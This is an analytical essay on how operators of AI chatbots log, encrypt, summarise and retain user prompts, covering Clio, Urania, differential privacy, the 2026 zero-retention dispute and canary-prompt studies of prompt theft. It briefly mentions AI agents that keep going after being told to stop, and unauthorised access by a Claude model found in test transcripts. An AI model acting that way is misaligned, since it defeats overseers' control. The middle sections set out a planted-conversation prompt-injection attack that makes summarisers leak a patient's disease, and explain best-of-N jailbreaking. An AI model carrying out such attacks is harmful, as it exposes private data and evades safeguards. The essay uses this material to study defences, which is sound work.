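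Keyed pseudonyms give no protection if a thief steals the key along with the log, so a separate service should hold the key. An intruder who can send requests to that service could still submit every IPv4 address and match the results to the log. A limit of 1,000 requests a second would make this take about 50 days, giving the supplier time to notice.

### Keeping text apart from metadata

Many investigations start with metadata, so an operator can store it separately and keep it longer. In the hospital's log of the wrong scan, the metadata would go into one store and the five content fields into another, linked by a random reference number. The hospital would keep the metadata for six months and the content for 30 days, the same periods as for the triage chatbot. Staff looking for faults would see only the metadata. Anyone opening the content would need to give a reason and get a colleague's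 approval.

Investigators lose any log data that expires before anyone knows it matters. A 30-day store would have held every conversation from the supplier's nine-day leak. If the supplier had taken 40 days to notice, the store would have deleted the text from the first ten days, including the conversation that led to the first stolen record. The metadata would still list the customers, but wouldn't show whose bank details were stolen. If the patient with the wrong scan complained on day 31, the auditor would have only the metadata, which don't show the mistake.

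The metadata store still needs protection, because a file name such as "living-with-HIV.pdf" can reveal as much as many prompts do. Text also leaks into the wrong store, for example when a program fails and copies the prompt into its error message. The hospital can test for this by typing an invented phrase into the chatbot and searching every store for it the next day and again after 30 days. Separating the stores gives little protection if one administrator's password opens both.

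### Deleting data by destroying keys

Deleting text on schedule is difficult because copies remain in backups. The supplier's application can solve this by encrypting each conversation with a key that belongs to one customer and one day. A separate service holds the keys. When it destroys a key, every copy of that customer's text from that day becomes unreadable, including those in backups. For 30 days of conversations, the supplier would have at most 60,000 keys of 32 bytes each, which would take up less than 2 megabytes.

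The choice of keys determines what the supplier can delete. One key per day makes scheduled deletion easy but doesn't help when a single customer asks for erasure, and one key per customer has the opposite problem. Using a separate key for each customer each day handles both.

This method also suits a log that nobody is supposed to alter. A hash chain can cover the encrypted text, and deleting the key doesn't change that text, so later hashes still match. An auditor can confirm that an entry existed and that nobody has changed it, but can't read it. Anything in the chain that the supplier left unencrypted, such as an account number, stays readable, so the supplier should encrypt that too or use a pseudonym.

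To avoid storing thousands of keys, engineers often compute each daily key from a master key and the date. Deleting a daily key then achieves nothing, because anyone with the master key can compute it again. Backups of the key service cause the same problem unless they expire quickly.

Encryption can protect old conversations from an intruder who controls the application if the application has only a public key, which encrypts but can't decrypt, and investigators keep the matching private key on another machine. That machine would then have to destroy its keys on schedule. The intruder could still read new conversations as they arrive.

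Investigators also can't search the conversations while they are encrypted. To find the outsider's address, the supplier would have had to decrypt all 18,000 conversations. It could avoid this by storing a keyed hash of each email's recipient beside the encrypted text. A search for the address's hash would then find the 415 emails without decrypting the other conversations. The hash key has to last for the whole search period, which is acceptable for the recipients of outgoing emails but would be riskier for customers.

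An intruder may want to destroy the keys to remove evidence, and wiping 2 megabytes of keys takes an instant. The service should therefore require two people to approve any unscheduled deletion. When the supplier suspends automatic deletion after a breach, the suspension has to cover the keys too.

### Summaries in place of text

An operator may not need individual conversations to learn how people use its system. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this purpose. One Claude model writes a short description of each conversation and leaves out private details. The system converts the descriptions into embeddings, groups similar ones, and drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group. In a final audit, a model removes summaries that still contain private information.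 Analysts see the titles, summaries and counts.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio has also helped with security by finding a network of automated accounts that were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. It also showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers were wrongly flagging requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

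For safety work, however, Anthropic turns off some of Clio's protections. It keeps small groups, skips the final audit and can trace results back to accounts, though only a few authorised staff can see the results. The summaries serve as an index to suspicious conversations, which designated staff then read. An operator that had kept only summaries could have noticed the network, but couldn't have closed its accounts.

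In 2026 Anthropic opened the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations, for a total of about 750,000. The researchers received categories and counts but did not see the conversations.

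This made mistakes hard to find. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one whether or not it exists. If a security team asked what was suspicious about each conversation, the answers would therefore cast suspicion on every customer.

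Anthropic's staff read every summary before release. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries, but could not. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

### Planted conversations

The Imperial College researchers worked from finished summaries. An attacker could instead plant conversations among those the system is about to summarise. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried this on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations as targets.

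Suppose the system drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations, and an attacker knows a patient's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker submits 49 conversations that mention those details, so the system keeps the group only if the patient's conversation joins it. The attacker also puts prompt injections in the planted conversations to make one model copy the text unchanged and another include the patient's disease in the summary. The attacker then searches the published summaries for the known details and reads the disease beside them.

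When Clio used Qwen models and there were 1,000 other conversations, the attack named a disease for 65 per cent of targets, and 98 per cent of those answers were right. With Claude models, it named one for 17 per cent of targets and was always right. With Claude models and 100,000 other conversations, it still succeeded for 2 per cent, although the attacker knew five symptoms in this test. In a separate test, Clio's audit step flagged none of the 163 summaries that had revealed a disease across four families of models, and it gave more than half of them its best privacy rating.

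Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but impractical, because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards, samples randomly from a very large number of conversations, and has staff review the summaries. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in time. They also built a version of the attack that hides the disease in a harmless-looking summary about a research paper.

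Random sampling is probably Anthropic's best defence. If a study used 1 conversation in 100, the attacker would have to plant about 4,900 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the patient's conversation would have only a 1 per cent chance of being included. A hospital that summarised all its conversations would not have this protection, but it would be much safer if it never published the summaries, because the attacker has to read them.

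*CanaryBench* (2026) offers an easy check for accidental leaks. It plants unique strings in invented conversations and searches the summaries for them, much like the test with an invented phrase. Passing would be little evidence that the summaries are safe from an attacker who writes prompt injections.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on models following their instructions. Differential privacy instead limits mathematically how much any one record can affect a result. An analysis M satisfies it if, for any two data sets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E,

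Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing one conversation can make a result at most 10.5 per cent more likely. When ε is 5, the same change can make a result up to 148 times as likely. The other term, δ, is a tiny allowance for exceptions and is often zero.

The simplest method adds random noise to a count. One conversation changes the count by at most 1, and noise with an average size of 1/ε hides that difference. The supplier's assistant uses the solar guide in about 71 conversations a day. If ε is 0.1, the noise has an average size of 10, so the supplier might publish 64 or 83. A rise to 150 would still be obvious, but nobody could tell whether a particular customer had asked about solar panels.

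*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to Clio's task. The system, built at Google, groups conversations with a noisy algorithm and drops groups whose noisy size is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes each summary using only the most common keywords. That model never receives a conversation, so a prompt injection can't make it repeat one.

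Stronger privacy settings made the summaries less detailed. At the weakest setting, they covered 72 per cent of the topics in a version without privacy protection. At the strongest they covered 8 per cent, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting had a total ε of about 5, counting the separate amounts for grouping, group sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list. Few people would call the corresponding factor of 148 strong protection, although it is a worst case.

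Annamalai and colleagues also ran their attack on Urania with very weak privacy settings. With Claude models and an ε of 25, the attacker answered correctly 48 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent against Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the summary, so the attacker could no longer trust the summary.

Google has since used Urania with a much smaller ε. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. The researchers could describe about 800 groups and rank countries by how people used the tool, but the noise ruled out precise comparisons of prompt wording.

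Random sampling probably helped here too. If an analysis includes each conversation with probability q, a standard result gives

overall ε = ln(1 + q × (e^ε − 1))

Sampling 1 conversation in 100 would lower ε from 1.6 to about 0.04. A security team can't sample this way, because the sample would leave out 99 of every 100 attacks.

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, not one person. For someone with 20 conversations in the data, an ε of 0.04 becomes 0.8, which allows the probability of a given output to change by a factor of about 2.2 depending on whether their conversations are included. Heavy users therefore get less protection than readers might infer from the published figure.

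In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) publish an artificial table instead of summaries. Each row describes an invented conversation by categories, such as a symptom and the test a doctor suggested, and the combinations occur about as often as in the real data. On one public data set, answers based on the table were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those from the best earlier method. The table was less useful for long sequences in which a user moves from topic to topic, and investigators often need such sequences. Chen and colleagues leave out questions about individual records, which they call "inherently less compatible with privacy".

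### Why totals rarely lead to the first request

During the attack on the supplier, customers asked the same questions as before, so a summary of topics would have looked normal. A daily count of emails to addresses outside the customer list would have jumped from zero to about 46. With ε at 0.1, a simple threshold on the noisy count, set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of days, would catch a day like that about three times in four. The supplier would probably have discovered the leak within two days instead of nine.

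But the count could not have led engineers to the conversation that produced the first email. The definition of differential privacy rules this out. If δ is zero and an alarm has a false alarm rate of α, then k malicious conversations can raise the chance of an alarm to at most

e^(kε) × α

| Malicious conversations in a day | Highest possible chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% |
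| 46 | 99.5% |

A single malicious conversation is therefore almost impossible to detect from the noisy data alone, however good the detector is. Clio has no such formula, but its minimum group sizes have a similar effect, and Tamkin and colleagues accept that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. The supplier also cannot tell which customers to phone if it knows only that there were 415 emails in total.

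The supplier could use totals to detect possible intrusions and encrypted records to investigate them. Staff would check daily counts with random noise added. If the number of emails sent to outside addresses jumped, an engineer would search the keyed hashes of recipients, and two people would have to approve decrypting the matching conversations. Most customers' text would stay encrypted, though the supplier would still have to store it for a while.

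The table assumes that an operator uses each technique alone, and its entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Technique | Detecting change | Finding an attacker | Auditing a decision | Notifying victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Good | Poor if the filter masks the attacker's address | Partial, since it may remove the detail that mattered | Possible only if account numbers survive |
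| Keyed pseudonyms | Good | Good within one key's period, or longer with old keys | Good if the text remains | Good while the operator has the key |
| Text stored briefly, metadata for longer | Good | Good at first, weaker once the text expires | Good at first, then partial | Good, but what each person lost becomes unclear |
| One encryption key per customer and day | Needs readable metadata or decryption | Good until the key goes, but searching is slow | Good until the key goes | Good until the key goes |
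| Summaries like Clio's | Good for changes in topic | Possible for groups, if results lead back to accounts | Very poor | Very poor |
| Differentially private totals | Good for changes that affect many conversations | Very poor | Very poor | Very poor |

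## How long should prompts be kept, and who should hold them?

The electricity supplier's plan uses encryption and pseudonyms, but it still stores weeks of conversations. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and their business customers disagreed over whether a model's provider should hold such a store. The dispute concerned zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's commitment not to store prompts and outputs after answering a request, subject to stated exceptions.

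Those exceptions can leave a provider with a good deal of data. Under its ordinary ZDR agreements, Anthropic stores no prompts or outputs unless it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse, but it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. It could know that an account set off a classifier at 14:05 without having the text that triggered it. Customers need approval for these agreements. A business without one can expect OpenAI to keep its prompts in abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm.

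### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days' storage of all prompts and outputs for its "Mythos-class" models, even for customers with ZDR. The first two such models were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, and Claude Fable 5, which is the same model with extra safeguards. The rule applied on every platform that offered them, including the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Customers could keep ZDR if they stayed with older models. Consumers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

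Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* justifies keeping prompts on the grounds that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker resubmits a prompt with small changes, often hundreds of times, until a version succeeds. If each variation has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting past the model's refusals, and the chances are independent, at least one of 500 variations would succeed about 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰), even though nearly all of them would fail.

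This is a weak argument for keeping prompts for 30 days, though, because a burst of near-identical prompts shows up within hours. A detector can match them by hashing short, overlapping stretches of text, much as Blacklight does with images. Anthropic's other examples, state espionage and data extortion campaigns, are better reasons to keep prompts that long. An extortionist may spend weeks moving from one victim to the next, and a request to sort a folder of files looks suspicious only beside an earlier request to break into the computer that held them.

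Anthropic also limited who could read the stored text. In June, its staff could open a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers did this work, using tools that blocked copying and exporting. A log they could not alter recorded each access. Some customers could add their own encryption keys and receive a record of who had viewed their data.

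The wording has since become looser. The December version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives "potential harm", without the word "serious", as an example of what can lead to human review, and no longer mentions tools that prevent copying. In June, the exception to deletion covered data that formed part of a safety investigation. By late July, it covered anything that Anthropic's automated systems had flagged, which is broader because a program can flag a conversation without anyone opening an investigation. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page, also current, still refers to investigations and describes the 30 days as a minimum.

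None of this proves that Anthropic reads or keeps more than it did in June, and the company calls the exceptions rare. But if classifiers flagged even 0.1 per cent of 10 million requests a day, 10,000 requests would become exempt from the 30-day limit every day. A customer who wants to know how long its data will be kept needs to know the flag rate as well as the time limit.

### What customers objected to

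According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, most of the businesses that the company consulted accepted that stored records help to catch misuse, but the rule still caused problems for many of them, especially in regulated industries. A company that gives a new supplier custody of sensitive data has to tell its own customers and change its contracts. Some companies also strictly limit who may see legally privileged documents or drug safety reports, and do not allow Anthropic's reviewers to see them.

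CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data breaks privacy frameworks and the GDPR. The claim about the GDPR is wrong as a general statement, because the regulation lets a controller store personal data for as long as it can show a need, and many companies could justify a month. The harder obstacles were probably professional secrecy and promises the companies had already made to clients.

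### OpenAI's offer in August

On 19 August, OpenAI announced that eligible business customers could use its most capable models with zero data retention (ZDR), and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the announcement with Anthropic's data-logging requirement.

OpenAI did not dispute Anthropic's reasoning. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company agrees that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, and adds the case of an AI agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop. Its existing safety checks for ZDR customers assessed each interaction separately. Private Safety Processing assesses related ones together, as follows:

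1. The customer's prompts and the model's answers go into storage that the customer controls.
2. OpenAI's automated systems read them there and look for patterns of misuse.
3. If they find one, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI's staff receive only its category and severity.
4. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can look up the conversations in its own records, and can choose to show them to OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

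The name is a little misleading, since somebody does retain the data under this system. A law firm that had never logged its prompts would have to start, and a thief could then steal the logs or a court could demand them.

OpenAI's promise also has limits, and Vaughan-Nichols (2026) pointed out several of them the next day in *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System*. Businesses have to apply for ZDR, and people who use ChatGPT on their own accounts can't have it. Some features, such as stored conversation threads, can't work without keeping data. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. It can also withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models after giving written notice.

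OpenAI's documentation describes two arrangements for customers who lose ZDR in this way. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores the customer's text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews it unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI can keep text that its classifiers flag and have its staff read it. OpenAI's announcement criticised others for having this second option, but OpenAI has kept it for selected customers instead of all of them.

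### Anthropic's answer: records in the customer's cloud

Anthropic changed course on 1 September, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR for their own internal applications, though Anthropic can withdraw this temporary ZDR, for instance after misuse. The default remained 30 days, and in November Anthropic applied it to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as well. The Stack reports that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they choose where and under what retention policy. That is more accurate than the CX Today headline, which says that Anthropic dropped its retention requirement.

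Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, explains that conversations go to the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems analyse them there for signs of stolen passwords or keys and of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons. When they detect a pattern, they create a "Safety Case", a report without the prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects it and looks up the conversations. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy of the text after the transfer, and their staff can't review it. For customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leave its environment.

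Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company to store the data and move it in and out. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes that customers now also have to staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank already employs people to do this, but at the hospital it might fall to the one engineer who also maintains the booking system.

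| Arrangement | Where the text is after the answer | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud platform for 30 days, or longer if flagged | Automated systems, and approved reviewers in limited cases |
| Anthropic's temporary ZDR for Fable | Nowhere, apart from exceptions for law and misuse | Normally nobody |
| EFS with customer storage | In the customer's cloud account | The customer's staff and the automated monitors |
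| OpenAI's default | With OpenAI for up to 30 days, or longer in some cases | Automated systems and OpenAI's reviewers |
| OpenAI's ZDR | Nowhere, apart from flagged images and data that some features need | Normally nobody, apart from reviewers of flagged images |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff and OpenAI's automated systems |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | On OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | Automated systems, and people only if the law requires it |
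| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if its classifiers flag the text | OpenAI's reviewers |

Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate for its new system, so readers can't tell from them whether monitoring works as well on data that customers hold. Anthropic mentions a "rolling window" of traffic but doesn't give its length, which customers most need to know when deciding how long to keep their logs. Its announcement also leaves unclear what Anthropic learns when a Safety Case goes to a customer, whereas OpenAI states that it receives the category and severity. Neither announcement explains whether the monitors compare one customer's records with another's. If they don't, they will miss a campaign that sends a few requests through each of many companies.

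### The case for keeping prompts

A provider that keeps no records can't investigate a complaint. Suppose a company reports that someone used the provider's model to attack its network last week. With logs, the provider can search for the company's name, find the account, read what the attacker learned and warn other targets. Without logs, it has only classifier results, and a clever attacker will have produced few of those.

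Old records also let investigators look for things that nobody had thought to check when the requests arrived. A running score for each account uses very little data, but it measures only what its designers expected. Anthropic still had hundreds of millions of transcripts, so it could search them again for signs that its first search had missed. This is how it found a fourth unauthorised access by a Claude model and could rule out other equally severe cases.

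Attackers increasingly hand long tasks to agents, which strengthens the argument. Pogorelec cites an operation that Anthropic documented in September 2026, in which an AI agent targeted roughly 50 organisations, delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The operation would have looked like a series of small, fairly ordinary technical jobs to a detector that retained nothing after each answer.

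Records can also help innocent customers, since a reviewer can read a flagged conversation before closing an account. If the provider has kept only a category and a severity score, it has to trust the classifier or ask the customer for the text.

A defender of ZDR can reply that its customers are unlikely to be criminals, because providers approve them individually and most are established companies. This is a good reply to worries about fraudulent accounts, but it doesn't cover stolen credentials. If an intruder uses a bank's key, the intruder's prompts aren't kept either, and Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from businesses.

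### The case against

Stored prompts can be stolen, demanded by a court, or used in ways the customer never agreed to. Anthropic says it has never trained on business data without permission and never will. That may well be true, but such a promise doesn't protect prompts from theft or a court order.

A provider's store of prompts is also an unusually good target for attackers, because it holds the secrets of thousands of organisations in one place. The most valuable text tends to come from the customers who most need confidentiality. Programmers paste passwords into prompts, lawyers paste drafts, and agents send whole folders of unreviewed files.

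Deleting prompts sooner, such as after 30 days, limits how many people a theft harms, but it may do little for these customers, who have the most to lose. A thief who wants the terms of a merger needs only one day of a bank's prompts.

### Two million bait prompts

Until late 2026, most of this argument rested on what might happen. The security company Dragos then measured some of it by putting canary tokens, pieces of bait that raise an alarm when someone uses them, into about two million prompts (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*).

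Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each contained its own fake secrets, including keys for Amazon's cloud, web links, server names and passwords (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*). The cloud keys worked but opened empty accounts in which Amazon logged every action. Since each secret existed in only one prompt, anybody who tried to use it must have got it from that prompt or a copy. Dragos could then look up which model, intermediary and privacy setting the prompt had used.

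The company also traced the path of its requests. It included a link to an image on its own server, so that any system that fetched the image revealed its address. It also sent slightly malformed requests to trigger error messages. Each intermediary wraps the error message it receives in its own, so the layers show the chain of intermediaries. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, several hundred of which passed through a system it could not identify.

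Attackers were stealing prompts at three providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest case, Dragos sent a couple of hundred cloud keys to one provider in a few short periods in late October, each key in a single request, and the attacker got every one. In some cases the attacker tried a key within hours, searched the account for other secrets and attempted to create new users to keep access. Secrets sent to two providers turned up together on one rented server, so the same attacker had probably broken into both.

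Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests at the gateway as they arrived. If so, no retention period, however short, would have protected those requests. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen prompts had a zero data retention (ZDR) setting.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one open marketplace, sellers offered models at the lowest price and logged whatever customers sent. Someone on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into a server's login. An intermediary was quietly passing some of its traffic to the same marketplace, and later told Dragos that it had stopped.

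The clearest evidence of a broken promise concerns a Chinese AI laboratory that Dragos does not name. Between July and October, its systems fetched the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for ZDR or no data collection. An automatic fetch alone doesn't show that a prompt was kept, since a safety scanner might open a link and store nothing. Stronger evidence came 24 days after Dragos sent one of the prompts, when somebody posted its link in a workplace chat and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it on six devices within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted the full link had a stored copy.

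OpenRouter, the gateway to many providers, responded on 22 November by removing three providers, taking 125 endpoints off its list of those eligible for ZDR, and notifying customers who might have been affected. It said it had not been breached itself. It did not name the three providers, and neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether they are the three that Dragos caught.

These results show that theft happens and that some ZDR settings do nothing, but not how often either happens. The two million bait prompts are not a random sample of what people send, and the customers of a cheap marketplace run different risks from a bank with a contract. Because Dragos withheld the names, buyers can't tell whether their own provider was involved. A canary detects only thieves who use the secret, so it misses those who collect text to read it or who recognise the bait. More than three providers could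 therefore have been breached.

### What a shorter period can prevent

The Dragos study helps to separate two kinds of theft that the retention dispute tends to run together. An intruder who copies a stored log gets everything in it, plus whatever arrives before someone notices. An intruder at the gateway gets only the new requests. If an operator handles n conversations a day, stores them for r days and takes d days to notice, the losses are

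intruder in the log: n × (r + d)

intruder at the gateway: n × d

The electricity supplier has about 2,000 conversations a day. If it keeps them for 30 days, the two kinds of intruder compare like this:

| Days until someone notices | Taken at the gateway | Taken from the log | Share of the log's loss due to storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 62,000 | 97% |
| 14 | 28,000 | 88,000 | 68% |
| 120 | 240,000 | 300,000 | 20% |

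A short retention period therefore protects very well against a quick raid but poorly against an intruder who stays for months. An intrusion that lasted from mid-July to mid-November would fall in the last row. For a company worried about that kind of attack, detecting the intruder sooner helps more than deleting prompts sooner. Detection may require some logs, but these can be records of who connected to the gateway, which need not contain any prompts.

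DeepSeek's exposed database is an example of the quick kind. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open the Chinese AI developer's database without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported the problem. A strict 30-day limit would not have removed any of the entries, since they went back only to 6 January and Wiz published its findings on 29 January, but requiring a password would have protected them all.

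Other copies leak before a provider's retention period starts. In a study of 42 chat platforms, researchers found that nine sent users' prompts word for word to trackers, the outside programs that websites use for advertising and to measure their audience. This count is a poor guide to the share of all prompts that leak this way, since a handful of services have most of the users. A ZDR agreement with the model's provider would not cover those copies, and the hospital could easily cause the same problem itself by adding an analytics program to its chatbot's page.

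### A court order to keep deleted chats

A retention period can also change after a user has relied on it. *The New York Times* and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might contain evidence, such as answers that reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

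OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them indefinitely, including chats from users who lived outside the United States or had never asked about a newspaper. OpenAI stored these chats separately and said that only a small legal and security team could open them. It objected that the order broke its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

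The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement that the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside. The publishers then asked for a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand it over in November, and Judge Stein affirmed the order in January 2026.

The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. The publishers therefore got those conversations because OpenAI had stored them routinely, probably in users' chat histories. The much larger disclosure came from chats that nobody had deleted, although most of the public argument had been about deleted ones. Removing identifying details gave those users some protection, within the usual limits of redaction.

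The preservation order did not cover business customers with ZDR, because there was nothing to preserve. This outcome in a real court case is the best evidence in ZDR's favour. It is weaker evidence for EFS and Private Safety Processing, because a court can order a customer who holds the logs to produce them. The customer at least learns of the demand and can contest it, whereas a provider might be under less pressure to fight on the customer's behalf.

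The current terms of both Anthropic and OpenAI allow for such orders, since each company deletes data after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise. No operator can promise its users more than this about data it stores, so a privacy notice that gives a fixed number of days without the exception is inaccurate.

### Whose store is safer?

Moving logs from a provider to its customers changes the worst loss more than the average loss. Suppose 1,000 companies use a provider, and any log store has a 1 per cent chance of theft each year, whoever runs it. If the provider holds all the logs, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that all 1,000 companies lose their conversations at once, an average of ten companies a year. If each company holds its own, the average is still ten, but about that many lose theirs in a typical year. If the companies are three times as likely as the provider to suffer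 a theft, because they have smaller security teams, that average rises to 30.

Big banks probably protect data at least as well as an AI company does, so it suits them to store their own prompts. A small clinic might be safer leaving prompts with its provider, or not having their text stored at all. Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 large customers, including the biggest US banks, so their satisfaction with it is weak evidence about what a clinic should do.

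Separate stores are also linked by the provider's monitor, which has to read the text in every store it analyses. An intruder who took over the monitor might therefore be able to read many customers' conversations. Customers should want to know whether the monitor can export text, and should keep their own log of each time it reads something. EFS lets them set up such a log.

Dishonest employees of the customer pose a more awkward problem. One who administers the store could delete conversations before the monitor analyses them, and one on the security team might receive the alert about their own activity. OpenAI's design partly deals with this because its staff also learn the category and severity, and can act on the account. The provider could also keep a hash of each conversation. It couldn't read the conversation from the hash, but it could tell if the customer later altered a record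 or failed to produce one.

### Facts that would settle the period

Neither company's announcement derives the thirty-day period from data. The most useful missing fact is how old records are when investigators first need them. A month is generous if nine in ten investigations need nothing older than two weeks, but close to useless for the cases that matter if half need records from the previous quarter.

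The published incidents don't settle how long to keep prompts. Users complained about most of the faults in Claude and Grok within a month. The false police tip, the visa applications and the unauthorised access in January probably went unnoticed for between ten weeks and seven months, so a 30-day log would have lost the first record of each. But these three incidents came from Anthropic's own tests, where keeping transcripts longer harms hardly anyone's privacy, so they don't show that Anthropic should keep customers' text for seven months.

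With enough cases, an operator could weigh one more day of storage like this. An extra day is worthwhile if

I × s × v > p × n × h

On the left, I is the number of investigations a year, s is the share that need records of exactly that age, and v is the value of having them. On the right, p is the yearly chance that someone steals the log, n is the number of conversations a day, and h is the harm from each stolen conversation.

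Suppose the electricity supplier has one serious investigation a year and a 5 per cent chance each year of having its log stolen. Keeping text for 90 days instead of 30 adds 120,000 conversations to the log, so an average of 6,000 more are stolen each year. If 10 per cent of investigations need records between 30 and 90 days old, the longer period makes one more investigation possible each decade, and about 60,000 more conversations are stolen in that time. If 50 per cent need them, it makes one more possible every two years, and about 12,000 more conversations are stolen in that time. The supplier might reasonably choose 90 days in the second case but not in the first, and at present it cannot know which case applies.

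Anthropic and OpenAI could partly answer this question with data they already have. They could rerun the same detectors on misuse their staff have confirmed, using only the last 1, 7, 14 or 30 days of traffic, and publish how many cases the detectors catch with each window. If they caught nearly as many with 7 days as with 30, keeping text beyond 7 days would add little to detection. The companies could also report how many investigations needed the text itself and how many needed only account details and times, which an operator can keep for longer at less risk.

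Regulators could ask what share of conversations the classifiers flag, how many of those flags a person later confirms, and how long the provider keeps the unconfirmed ones. Otherwise, the exception for flagged data could become a second log with no clear deletion date.

Canary prompts can test whether prompts are deleted when the provider promised. If someone uses the bait in one, a copy of it has survived at least until that date. A key tried within hours suggests that someone is copying live traffic, while the link opened on the 24th day shows that a copy had survived for more than three weeks. The hospital could run a small version of this test by inventing a patient with a web address that nobody else knows and mentioning the address to the chatbot once. If anyone visits the address after the provider's deletion date, a copy of the prompt was kept too long, though the visit alone won't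 show whether the provider, an intermediary or a thief kept it.
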